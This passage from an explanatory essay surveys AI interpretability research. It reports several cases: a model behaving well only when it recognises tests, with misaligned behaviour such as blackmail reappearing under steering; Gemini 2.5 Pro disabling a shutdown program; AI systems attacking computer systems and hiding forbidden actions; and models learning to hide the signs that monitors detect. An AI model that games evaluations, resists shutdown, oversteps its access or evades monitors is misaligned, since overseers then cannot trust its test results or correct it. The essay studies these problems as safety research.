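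Rich Caruana and colleagues describe a network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the records, because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the network's scores to decide who could safely go home, it would have denied them the care that had lowered their death rate.

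Testing on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the danger, because the network's predictions about those patients were right. Level 2 access would have been enough to find it, because a tester could add asthma to a patient's record and see the predicted risk fall. The tester would still need a reason to try asthma, out of all the entries in the record, and the medical knowledge to recognize that the result makes no sense as medical advice. Caruana and colleagues chose a less accurate model that they could read, so that they could find and correct such patterns.

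### When a system can tell that it is being tested

A network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input, if the user also fixes any random choices. So a model that behaves well only during testing must be responding to some difference between the test inputs and real ones. This is another case of changed inputs, but a worse one, because the difference that matters is whatever reveals that an input is a test.

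Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how this happened to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour, such as blackmail in an invented scenario, had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic dealt with this by steering, or changing a model's internal values while it runs. They compared the values for two contrasting prompts to find a pattern connected with being tested, then subtracted it while the model took the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

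If the original 0% had come from 1,000 independent tests, the usual upper bound would have been 0.3%, and the 8% rate after steering was more than 25 times that. The 8% is also an imprecise estimate of the rate in real use, because steering only partly removed the model's awareness of the tests and may have changed other things. Google DeepMind regards ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty of the method. Still, the experiment showed that the 0% was unreliable.

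Developers could in principle avoid the problem with tests that no model can distinguish from real use. Google DeepMind thinks such tests are very hard to make, at least in the long run, as models get better at spotting them. In this case, researchers learned something from inside the model that they could not easily have learned by running it, though they understood only a small part of how it works.

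### Why two interpretability teams changed their aims

Cases like this one led the Google DeepMind team to give up its main ambition of reverse-engineering whole networks, a change it announced in December 2025. The team now works on specific safety problems and judges methods by whether they succeed at measurable tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

One reason was the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, tools that describe a network's activity as a few features from a long list. The team had spent much of 2024 on them and had expected classifiers built on these features to do better on unfamiliar inputs, where test results stop being reliable. Mostly, they did not. The descriptions also left out much of what the network was doing, with no sign that further work would close the gap. The other reason was that newer models behave in ways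 worth investigating now, including deception and resistance to being shut down.

Some of these investigations need no access to the system's internals. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving a series of maths problems that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown program. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. They added an instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else, and after that it always complied. This is an excellent example of Shen's level 2, because the researchers guessed at the cause and ran a test that could have refuted their guess.

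Neel Nanda, who leads the team, does not think models can realistically be understood well enough to give robust guarantees, according to a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises a more modest hope of picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time and relying on other methods for the rest. Taken literally, those figures mean missing about a fifth of the concepts.

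Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Its main aim used to be a full understanding of how networks work, as Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, recalls. Over the past year it has moved towards research that should help with safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey gives these reasons:

- Safety staff need to understand misaligned behaviour now, and to catch it during training and use.
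- Reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may become a less effective way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
- AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators have to find out why.

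The point about monitoring weakens the lesson of the Gemini experiment, where the investigation was easy because the source of the model's confusion appeared in its written reasoning. Written reasoning was never a complete record of what a network computes, and if models produce less of it, investigators will more often have to examine the network's internals.

### The case for still aiming at full understanding

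*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from the same month as Google DeepMind's announcement, defends the older aim. Its author works at OpenAI but was giving a personal opinion. The essay compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values as it runs. Each printout gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form a wrong picture. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state and often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer had not noticed making.

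The essay also argues that if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. This applies directly to changed inputs. Someone who understands why the method works has a better chance of seeing which changes would break it, including the change to a future model that may be very different from today's.

The essay cites smaller circuits as evidence of progress. The circuit researchers used in 2022 to explain how a language model picks the right name in a sentence has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in all. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, OpenAI trained new models specifically to have simple circuits, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. The essay predicts that researchers will be able to extend the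 method to existing models, but they have not yet shown this. According to the essay, every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests of explanations devised so far.

A commenter on the essay doubts that full understanding is possible even in principle, because a large model contains more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. The commenter argues that looking up only the details relevant to one question would not solve this, because a perfect answer would also have to show that nothing else in the model overturns it.

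Showing that no message could set off a hidden behaviour requires accounting for everything the model might do. An investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a particular server last week doesn't need such a complete account, and can instead propose a cause, remove it and run the model again.

Another commenter sees a danger in depending on partial methods. If developers train a model to avoid setting off a monitor, the model may learn to hide the signs that the monitor detects instead of stopping the behaviour. The monitor's clean record would then be weak evidence about the model, for much the same reason that Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% is. The commenter hopes that a fuller understanding would be harder to evade and would let developers correct the cause of the behaviour, but thinks that reaching it may take ten years.
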